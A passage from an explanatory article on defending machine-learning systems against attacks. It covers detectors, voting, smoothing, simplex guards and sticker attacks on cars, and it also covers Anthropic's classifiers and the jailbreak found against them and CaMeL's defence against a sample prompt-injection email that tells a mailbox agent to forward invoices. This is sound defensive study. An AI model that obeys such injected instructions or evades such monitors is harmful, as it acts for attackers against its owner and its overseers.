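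| Requirement | Violations predicted | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centreline | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Aircraft's heading stays within 5 degrees of the centreline | 93% | 31% |
| Car stays within 5 metres of the lane centre | 98.5% | 60.5% |

If the car's monitor had used the median instead, 88% of its alarms would have been right, but it would have predicted only 63% of the violations. The researchers considered a missed violation much worse than a false alarm, which might only delay a flight.

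This method uses forecasting at run time. The monitor updates its forecast every second, so software can brake or hand over control of the vehicle when the forecast looks bad, which an estimate made before release would not allow.

In many of the taxiing simulations, the network guided the aircraft along an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres from it. A plausibility check on the network's outputs alone might have missed this error, since the aircraft was tracking a line. The monitor had a separate measurement of the aircraft's position, which a real system could get from GPS. This measurement should also help if an attacker fools the camera, although the simulations included no attackers, and an attacker might interfere with GPS too.

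With this method, the monitor can predict that the stop-sign car will cross the line only if it knows where the line is. A network that has missed the sign doesn't supply that location, but a map could. At 50 km/h the car travels about 42 metres in three seconds and needs about 31 metres to react and stop. A three-second warning would therefore be enough for the software, but a driver who took three seconds to respond would already be at the line.

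### When nearly every alarm is false

The monitor for the aircraft's heading had the lowest share of correct alarms, which Sharifi and colleagues attribute to heading violations being rarer than the others in their data. Attacks may be rarer still. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 harmless inputs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

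In general, if a share *r* of inputs is hostile, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and its false-alarm rate is *a*, the probability that an alarm is right is

*dr* / (*dr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, slightly fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate raises that share far more.

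| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Attacks caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The effect of the false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If the mailbox agent handles 200 messages a day and asks its owner about each alarm, the owner gets two needless questions a day, which is tolerable. But a hostile message arrives only once every 50 days. By then the owner will have approved about a hundred harmless messages and may approve the hostile one without reading it.

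The car is in a worse position because its camera takes 108,000 images an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,080 false alarms. The car can't brake for each of them. Engineers could require alarms on ten images in a row before the car brakes. This would filter out scattered false alarms, but not those that a dirty lens causes for minutes at a time.

Attackers also decide how many inputs are hostile. If they made one message in ten hostile, 91% of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss 5,000 attacks per million messages instead of 5. The 95% detection rate holds only for attacks like those used to test the detector.

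### Fooling the detector as well

An attacker who knows about a detector looks for an input that makes the network give the wrong label without triggering the detector. This is harder than fooling the network alone, but the detector is usually another trained model with flaws of its own. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed to evade them.

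Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing something is wrong with a picture and saying what it originally showed are much closer in difficulty than they appear. Researchers kept proposing detectors partly because the first task seems easier.

Tramèr's detectors are classifiers that may also refuse. Such a detector is robust around a picture *x*, up to distance ε, if it labels *x* correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every altered picture within ε of *x*. From any such detector one can build a classifier that always answers and withstands changes up to ε/2. It works like this:

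1. Give the picture to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use that label.
2. If the detector refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of the given one until the detector accepts one, and use the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture *x* by at most ε/2. The search will find a picture that the detector accepts, because *x* itself is in range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another picture *x′* first, *x′* is at most ε/2 from the altered picture, which is at most ε/2 from *x*, so *x′* is at most ε from *x*. Every label the detector gives within that distance is correct, so the classifier's answer is correct too. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

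This classifier couldn't run in a car, because searching all those pictures is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr uses the result mainly to judge whether claims about detectors are believable. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best classifier at the time got about 79% right when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range. A claim that a detector achieves 90% against changes of up to 8/255 implies a classifier that achieves 90% at 4/255, which would be a breakthrough. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

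Tramèr addresses the objection that a classifier with unlimited computing time might well be that good. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use more computing time to make a classifier robust, and that the main limit seems to be a shortage of training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did.

The theorem does not rule out useful detection. It relates detection at one distance to classification at half that distance, for any measure of distance, including the number of pixels changed. Leaving computing time aside, a detector that withstands any change to a tenth of a sign's pixels is therefore about as hard to achieve as a classifier that withstands any change to a twentieth. The theorem also concerns the worst input within a given distance, so a detector can fail by this standard and still stop careless attackers.

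It also doesn't count against a check that uses separate information. If the detector can use a map that the attacker can't alter, the corresponding classifier can use it too, and it would not be surprising if that classifier withstood stickers. The definition also counts every refusal of an altered picture as a success, but for the car, a refusal is a success only if the car can do something safe without a label.

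### Screening a language model

The best-documented detectors for language models are those that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to stop people from extracting dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes them. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The developers wrote a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and used language models to generate training examples from it. When a new danger emerges, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

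Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests. The developers then tested an improved version on 10,000 computer-generated attacks, and the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

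Anthropic then invited the public to attack the improved system. Within about a week, four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Participants could adapt their attacks, whereas the 4.4% was measured on a fixed set. The classifiers made attacks much more laborious but did not rule them out.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A first check that uses little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Part of the system reads the model's internal activations, as some image detectors do. The system needs about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of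 attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

The lower rate of refusing harmless requests matters when hostile requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile and both systems stop about 96% of them. Per million requests, the 2025 system would stop 96 attacks and refuse about 3,800 harmless requests, so about one refusal in 40 would be correct. Its successor would stop the same number of attacks but refuse only about 500 harmless requests, so about one refusal in six would be correct.

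Tramèr's theorem is of little use here, because attackers who write text don't have to stay within a small distance of a harmless message. The evidence has to come from people who try to break the system, and it applies to the kind of content they were trying to get. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, but "please forward the March invoices to this address" is a normal request from the mailbox's owner and an attack from a stranger. A classifier whose only input is the text can't distinguish the two.

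## Outvoting a wrong answer with redundant models or repeated runs

A redundant system can sometimes produce the right answer without detecting an error. Several channels each compute an answer, and a vote picks the result. In the stop-sign car, a channel might be a camera and the network that reads its pictures. If one channel returns "speed limit 50" and two return "stop", the car stops. Avižienis and colleagues call this masking, because the wrong answer never leaves the system.

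Masking can also hide a problem from the engineers. If one of three networks gets worse after an update, the other two outvote it and the car drives as well as before, until a second network fails. Avižienis and colleagues therefore recommend combining masking with error detection. If the voter records every disagreement, engineers can identify the faulty network and might also notice that someone is testing adversarial stickers.

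### The same vote against accidents and attacks

Suppose each of three channels misses 1% of stop signs, and each fails independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two channels miss the same sign, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%.

Now suppose an attacker has found a sticker that fools the first channel, and that such a sticker fools each of the other two with probability 0.6. The vote is right only if both of the others read the sign correctly, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the vote fails in 84% of the attacks that fool the first channel. The table extends both calculations to five channels and adds a case in which a sticker fools each further channel with probability 0.15.

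| Channels | Vote wrong by accident | Vote wrong under attack, probability 0.6 | Vote wrong under attack, probability 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 84% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 82% | 11% |

Two extra channels make accidental errors 30 times rarer but hardly affect the attacker with the better sticker. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a majority vote's failure probability under attack falls exponentially with the number of models, but the proof assumes that the models fail independently. When several channels fail from one cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Avižienis and colleagues class it as a gap in coverage, because the voter works as designed but the design rests on a false assumption about faults.

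A different voting rule, in which the car stops whenever any channel reports a stop sign, would help in this example. The attacker would have to fool all three channels, which happens in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the attacks that fool the first. However, if each channel also reports a nonexistent sign at 1% of junctions, the car will brake unnecessarily at almost 3% of them. Under this rule, an attacker who wants the car to brake in fast traffic also needs to fool only one channel.

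### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

The assumption of independence had already failed for ordinary software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system votes on the outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

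Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Version 7, from Virginia, failed 71 times, and versions 12 and 14, both from California, failed on all of those tests too. A vote among these three would have been no better than version 7 alone. If they had failed independently, all three would have failed together about once in 24 billion tests. This is one of the worst combinations, and many other trios would have done much better.

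Some of the shared faults came from mistakes that were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing removes individual slips more readily than shared misunderstandings, so the faults that survive are more likely to be shared. They caution that their result comes from one small application. It shows that a vote may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, but voting may still be useful.

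Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of the most critical systems, because joint failures would be too rare to count in any feasible test.

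Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. This removes the old objection to the expense of several teams, but versions written by one model could easily share that model's misunderstandings.

### Pictures that fool several networks

Neural networks trained for the same task also share weaknesses, so attackers can attack a network without having a copy of it. In a transfer attack, they compute an adversarial image on their own network and then try it on the target.

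Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred such attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. To test most of them, they altered 1,000 photographs to fool a network called ResNet-50, changing each colour value by at most 16/255 of its range, and then showed the altered photographs to other networks. With a widely used older attack, the photographs fooled VGG-16, which like ResNet-50 scans small filters across the picture, 57.9% of the time. They fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different structure, only 14.5% of the time. With one of the strongest recent attacks, the figures were 98.8% and 90.6%.

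An attacker who has fooled ResNet-50 needs to fool only one more of these three networks to defeat a majority vote. The older attack would do so on at least 58% of the pictures and the newer one on nearly 99%. The difference in structure therefore gave good protection against the older attack but little against the newer one. These attacks change the whole picture slightly, so the percentages don't apply directly to stickers.

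In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three networks of different designs on the same pictures of German traffic signs, then tested the networks and their majority vote on 6,315 others. On unaltered pictures, the networks were wrong 5.72%, 2.66% and 1.84% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least two networks would be wrong on the same picture about 0.30% of the time. The majority vote was wrong on 2.11% of pictures, more than the best network alone.

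A strong attack on the pictures raised the three networks' error rates to between 43% and 53%, and the majority vote's to 38%. Gao and colleagues also counted dangerous confusions, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. Under attack, the majority vote made 338 of these errors and the best single network made 118. A vote that summed the networks' confidence scores, giving more weight to the safer networks, made 48. When all three networks disagreed, the majority vote used the weakest network's answer, which probably explains part of the majority vote's poor result. A car could treat a three-way disagreement as an alarm instead.

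When confidence scores are added up, a network under attack can be wrong with such high confidence that it outweighs two that are right. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes attacks aimed at a group of three networks, each trained to resist attacks. The group got 51.9% of pictures right when it summed the networks' scores, and 57.4% when each network had one vote. Gao and colleagues do not report an attack designed against their voters, so their preference for weighted scores may not hold against an attacker who knows how the votes are counted.

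### Making the channels less alike

Hardening every channel in the same way can make adversarial inputs transfer between them more often. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes networks trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Each network became more robust on its own, but the networks also became more alike, and adversarial images transferred between them more often. An additional training method, LOTOS, reduced this transfer.

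*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a related experiment with 36 networks. Attack images computed on adversarially trained networks were more likely to fool other networks than images computed on ordinary ones. A car maker that publishes an adversarially trained network may therefore give attackers a better tool against other cars.

Diversity still makes attacks harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) covers a system whose developer releases one network publicly and uses another with a different design. An attacker with only the public network had to change more of a file to evade the hidden one. The attacker could do better by training several substitute networks and looking for changes that fooled them all, but this did not guarantee success.

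Language models have another source of shared weaknesses, because developers often train one model on another's answers. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect by counting how many different hostile inputs it took to get a harmful answer from every model in a group. They trained each model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.6.

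| Average number of inputs needed | Six models, five of them from one family | Eight models from five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shared training | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 answers | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude answers | 1.73 | 3.82 |

It took more attacks at each stage to defeat the more varied group, but shared training reduced the number in both groups. In a third group, of ten small models, the measure of joint resistance fell by 15% while the average resistance of individual models fell by 5.3%, so testing the models one at a time would have understated the change. An engineer who runs the mailbox agent on three models and takes a vote should therefore ask how each model was trained as well as who developed it.

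Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend measuring the correlation between failures wherever possible instead of assuming that channels fail independently. They also warn that extra channels add complexity and more places to attack. For the stop-sign car, the measurement would have to include pictures designed to fool all the networks at once.

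### Five ways for channels to differ

Delseny and colleagues list five ways to make machine-learning channels dissimilar and the problems each might help with. The last column of the table covers an attacker who uses a sticker.

| What differs | Problems it might help with | Value against a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted training sets, noise | Some, but networks trained on different pictures of the same signs can share weaknesses |
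| Type of model | Weaknesses of one type of model | Some, though strong attacks transfer between types |
| Software framework | Faults in the framework | Almost none if the weights are the same |
| Sensors | Local weaknesses of the component | Potentially large, if the sticker affects only one sensor |
| Hardware | Hardware failures | Almost none, because every chip computes the same wrong label |

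Other kinds of dissimilarity can help against other attacks. If someone plants false pictures in one training set, a network trained on a separate set can outvote the corrupted one. Different software could help against a file that exploits a bug in one image-decoding library, and different chips could help against the attacker with the hairdryer. An engineer therefore has to choose the kind of dissimilarity based on the threat model. Delseny and colleagues add that truly dissimilar channels are hard to obtain, because people usually choose machine learning for tasks that no other technique does as well.

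Giving redundant models different sensors looks like the most promising way to make them differ against stickers, since a lidar scanner could still measure the sign's outline with laser pulses. But one physical object can affect both camera and lidar. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked driving systems that combine the two, using a computer to adjust the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the combined system no longer detected it. Changing the shape alters both the camera image and the laser reflections, so an attacker can search for a shape that defeats both.

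The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and several systems. The researchers also 3D-printed such objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidar. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software hit the object in every run. The attackers had detailed knowledge of the software and had to manufacture a solid object. That takes more work than printing a sticker, so the second sensor made the attack harder, but it did not make the two channels fail independently. An attacker has less access to a map than to either sensor, because nothing placed at the roadside changes the map.

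### Asking the same model again

Instead of building several channels, an engineer can run one model several times. This doesn't help with a network that always gives the same label to the same picture. A language model's output is partly random, so the mailbox agent could plan its response to a message three times, starting afresh each time, and send an email only if at least two of the plans include it. If the agent obeys a hostile message with probability *q* in one run, at least two of the three runs obey it with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

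| Agent obeys in one run | Agent obeys by majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% |

Voting makes occasional lapses much rarer. An attacker who sends the first message 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding against a single run but only about a 0.3% chance against the vote. But if the attacker finds wording that works more than half the time against a single run, the vote makes the attack more likely to succeed. Attackers will therefore look for a better message instead of repeating a poor one. Angell and colleagues' worst paraphrase, which raised the probability of a harmful answer to 19%, would still succeed against the vote about 9% of the time.

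### A vote over noisy copies

Repeated runs become useful for pictures if each run receives a slightly different copy of the picture. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses such copies to obtain a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of the camera picture, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s* to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.

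Let *p*₁ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture shorter than

*R* = (*s*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can change the result of the vote. Length is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the function that gave the distance to the nearest error in noise. If *s* is 0.5, *p*₁ is 0.99 and *p*₂ is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

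The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. At first, 1% of the copies lie on the wrong side of the network's boundary. In the worst case for the defender, the boundary is flat and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. A change of length 0.5 then puts about 9% of the copies on the wrong side, and a change of 1.0 puts about 37% there. The share reaches one half at 1.16, and only then can the vote change. Against a single run, the attacker would need to move only one picture just over the boundary.

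Nobody knows *p*₁ exactly, so the system estimates it by counting labels. If 100 copies all get the same label, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when *s* is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the radius rises to about 1.9. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the system would have to run the network 3,000 times per second for the smaller radius and three million times per second for the larger one.

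The network must also classify noisy pictures, which reduces its accuracy. Researchers measure certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the accuracy at 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification.

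The sticker on a tenth of the sign changes the picture by a length of about 61, more than 50 times the radius in the example. To cover it with the same probabilities, *s* would have to be about 26 on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, and no network could recognise a sign in that much noise. The proof also doesn't cover many fainter attacks. A change of 16/255 in every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture has length 24, and one of the strongest attacks tested by Wang and colleagues fooled a smoothed network on 69.4% of the pictures. Those changes were far longer than the radius, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

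### Covering the patch with a mask

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) was designed to defend against stickers. It assumes that the attacker can change one patch of limited size as much as they like, but nothing outside it. The defence moves a mask across the picture so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask position covers it completely.

The network first labels the picture with each mask applied in turn. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. If they don't, the system takes each mask that produced a minority label, keeps it in place and adds every mask in the set, one at a time, as a second mask. If all these doubly masked pictures still get that minority label, it is the answer. If no minority label passes this test, the majority label is the answer.

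For the proof, suppose the network reads the clean sign correctly with any two masks on it. A mask that covers the sticker then gives the label "stop", so a unanimous first round must also give "stop". If that mask is in the minority, it passes the second test, because the sticker stays hidden and every second mask gives "stop". A mask that gives a wrong label fails the test when a second mask covers the sticker. The final answer is therefore "stop" even if most masks give a wrong label in the first round.

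On ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of clean pictures, and its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch placed anywhere and covering 2% of the picture. With six mask positions along each side, the network needs 36 runs if every masked copy gets the same label, and up to 36 more for each copy whose label differs from the majority. This takes far less computation than smoothing with 100,000 copies, but it is still demanding for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

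The masks have to be larger than the patch so that a limited number of positions can cover every location. For a patch 32 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, 36 positions require masks 64 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 16% of the picture. A square sticker covering a tenth of the picture would be about 71 pixels wide and require masks 96 pixels wide. The network would then have to recognise a stop sign with up to 37% of it hidden. This may be feasible for some signs because their shape and colour are distinctive, but the engineers would have to show it on their own test pictures.

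The 62.1% guarantee does not cover two separate stickers, a slightly larger sticker or a change of lighting across the whole sign. The figure is also an average over test pictures. To check whether a picture is in the certified share, engineers need the clean version and its correct label, which the car doesn't have when it encounters a stickered sign. The maker therefore has to estimate how many signs on real roads would pass the check.

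### Tolerance or prevention

Whether these methods count as fault tolerance depends on the system boundary. Inside a smoothed classifier, the network mislabels some noisy copies and the vote masks those errors, which is tolerance. At the level of the driving software, the classifier is a single component that gives the right label despite a small change to its input, which Delseny and colleagues would call robustness. Training the network on noisy or masked pictures is closer to fault prevention, because it changes the weights so that the network makes fewer of these errors.

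This choice affects the calculation of the car's failure rate. Suppose the network misses one sign in 1,000 after smoothing. An engineer who uses that figure for the network and then counts the vote as another layer of protection has counted the vote's benefit twice.

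## Limiting the harm a fooled component can do

Votes and masks fail against some stickers, so engineers also have to plan for cases where the network confidently labels a stop sign "speed limit 50" and the error goes uncorrected. They can still restrict what the car does in response. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs that place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check by conventional means. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend safety monitors for autonomous road vehicles, to reduce the risk from complex learned components while keeping their benefits.

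### A simple controller in reserve

In a simplex arrangement, a high-performance controller, often a learned one, runs the system most of the time. The backup is a much simpler controller that engineers have verified thoroughly and that can do little more than keep the system safe. A switch transfers control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. The safety argument rests on the backup and the switch, however complicated the high-performance controller is.

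The switch has to act early enough. Suppose the car's simple controller can only brake, at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs this distance to stop:

*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/8

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop when the line is *d* metres away:

*v* = √(4 + 8*d*) − 2

| Distance to the stop line | Highest speed |
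|---|---|
| 31 m | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h |
| 5 m | 17 km/h |

These speeds form a physical envelope. The learned software can drive without restriction inside the envelope, and a guard takes over when the car is about to leave it. The guard uses the car's speed, position and the map, but not the network's label, so a sticker on the sign does not affect the guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. They add that designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception of other traffic.

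### The same attack at two junctions

Suppose the stop-sign car has this guard, with an extra 5 metres to allow for errors in the map and the car's position. The car approaches the old junction at 50 km/h. The stickered sign makes the network return "speed limit 50" for every image, so the driving software holds the car's speed. When the line is 36 metres away, the guard takes over and stops the car about 5 metres short of it. The car meets its requirement even though the attack on the network succeeded.

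At the unmapped roadworks sign, the guard has no stop line to calculate from, and the car drives through at 50 km/h. An automatic emergency brake might be the last protection, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions, the kind a missed stop sign is likely to cause.

The maker could also cap the car's speed at 30 km/h on roads with registered roadworks. The car would miss the sign just as often, but a collision would do less harm because the car would carry 64% less kinetic energy into it.

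An attacker might instead hold up a fake stop sign to make the car brake in traffic. Suppose the guard limits braking to 4 m/s² for a sign and allows 8 m/s² only for obstacles that a radar detects. A driver behind, also at 50 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². To avoid a collision, this driver needs a gap of 22.6 metres if the car brakes at 8 m/s², but only 10.5 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². The limit therefore protects some of the drivers who follow too closely.

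### Sticker attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. The cars' networks are secret, so the researchers computed the stickers on public networks, a method called a transfer attack. They drove each car at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, on the roof of a car park in sunny weather.

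The researchers tried 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign, three times each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other networks. The researchers judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the tests do not show how a car that brakes for signs by itself would have behaved.

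They also found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. The three cars behaved as if the sign were still there until they had passed that place.

Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because one correct reading anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to remember it. It also makes it easier to fake a sign, because one wrong reading is enough too. Suppose an approach has *m* segments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in each segment independently with probability *x*. The chances of success are

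hiding a sign: *xᵐ*

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*

If *x* is one half and there are five segments, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and fakes one 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks on academic networks, with measurements at distances up to 30 metres. The attackers had full knowledge of the networks.

| Attack | Average success per image | Success with memory |
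|---|---|---|
| Hiding attack A | 57% | 6.6% |
| Hiding attack B | 87% | 45% |
| Hiding attack C | 48% | 5.2% |

A fake-sign attack from the same paper as attack B had a calculated success rate of 88% with memory.

The memory may help explain why the attacks on real cars did so poorly, but the road tests don't show this. The only car the stickers fooled had a memory, and the car without one withstood all six stop-sign attacks. The formula also assumes the segments are independent, so it underestimates a sticker that works either during the whole approach or not at all.

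Remembering a sign also helps only if the car reads it early enough. Attack A hid the stop sign in almost every image taken from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. In the calculation, the attack fails if the car first reads the sign at 8 metres. But the car needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h), so it would cross the line at about 37 km/h while correctly displaying the sign. An engineer who relies on the car remembering signs should measure how often an attack hides the sign until it is too late to brake.

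### Safe states and recovery

A guard that takes over needs a safe state to bring the system to. Bloomfield and Rushby separate safe failures from unsafe ones, and give the example of a failed train that stops until staff take it out of service. A car can often stop at the roadside, but stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than driving on. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its reserve controller must be able to keep it flying and land it.

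Entering a safe state can also be disruptive. Nuclear power stations therefore have a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the emergency shutdown. It keeps the plant running within safe limits and makes shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. The main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency brake would treat it as an unknown obstruction and stop hard. A safety system between the two could change lanes earlier as a precaution.

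Many commercial systems have simpler fallbacks. In October 2020, five experienced practitioners at Finnish companies described machine-learning projects in fields such as banking and media. They found hard limits on outputs, such as keeping a pricing model within a range that managers would accept, more useful than hard limits on inputs. One had used a default output, such as a list of the most popular items when a recommendation model returned nothing acceptable. They considered redundant models worthwhile for mature projects but expensive, and they had rarely seen input checks in use. The failures they described came from bad data, software mistakes and outdated models, so their preferences are only weak guidance on defending against attacks.

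*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* warns that restoring a system to an earlier state after a failure can bring back results that no longer apply. In its example, an agent increases the number of channels in a battery's cooling plate from eight to twelve. If the agent then resumes from a checkpoint made before the change, it may simulate the old plate and produce a well-formed report that looks like evidence for the new one.

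Restoring yesterday's copy of the mailbox agent's memory removes a hostile instruction planted this morning, but not one planted last week. A rollback also cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent. The designers could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes to give the owner a chance to cancel it.

Repair also depends on someone noticing the attack. A guard can hide an attack, just as a vote can, so the car's maker should record every time a guard takes over. If one car's guard takes over at many signs, the camera may be dirty, but if many cars' guards take over at the same sign, someone should inspect that sign. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet stays in service. The gain may be smaller under attack, because an attacker can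 design a new sticker for the repaired network.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The mailbox agent needs a different kind of envelope because the laws of physics don't limit the instructions an email can contain. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to limit the impact of prompt injection. One way is to decide on the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text.

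CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) illustrates it with a small task that would suit the mailbox agent, finding Bob's email address in a set of messages and sending him the text "Meeting at 3pm". CaMeL handles the task as follows.

1. A privileged language model reads the owner's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
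2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them where the privileged model can't see them.
3. A quarantined language model, which has no access to tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. These labels are known as capabilities.
5. Before sending the text, the interpreter runs a security policy, a function that inspects the action and the labels and then allows or denies the action.

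Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction for the agent to forward the owner's invoices to an outside address. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and it can't forward anything. The program has no step for forwarding invoices, and the message can't add one.

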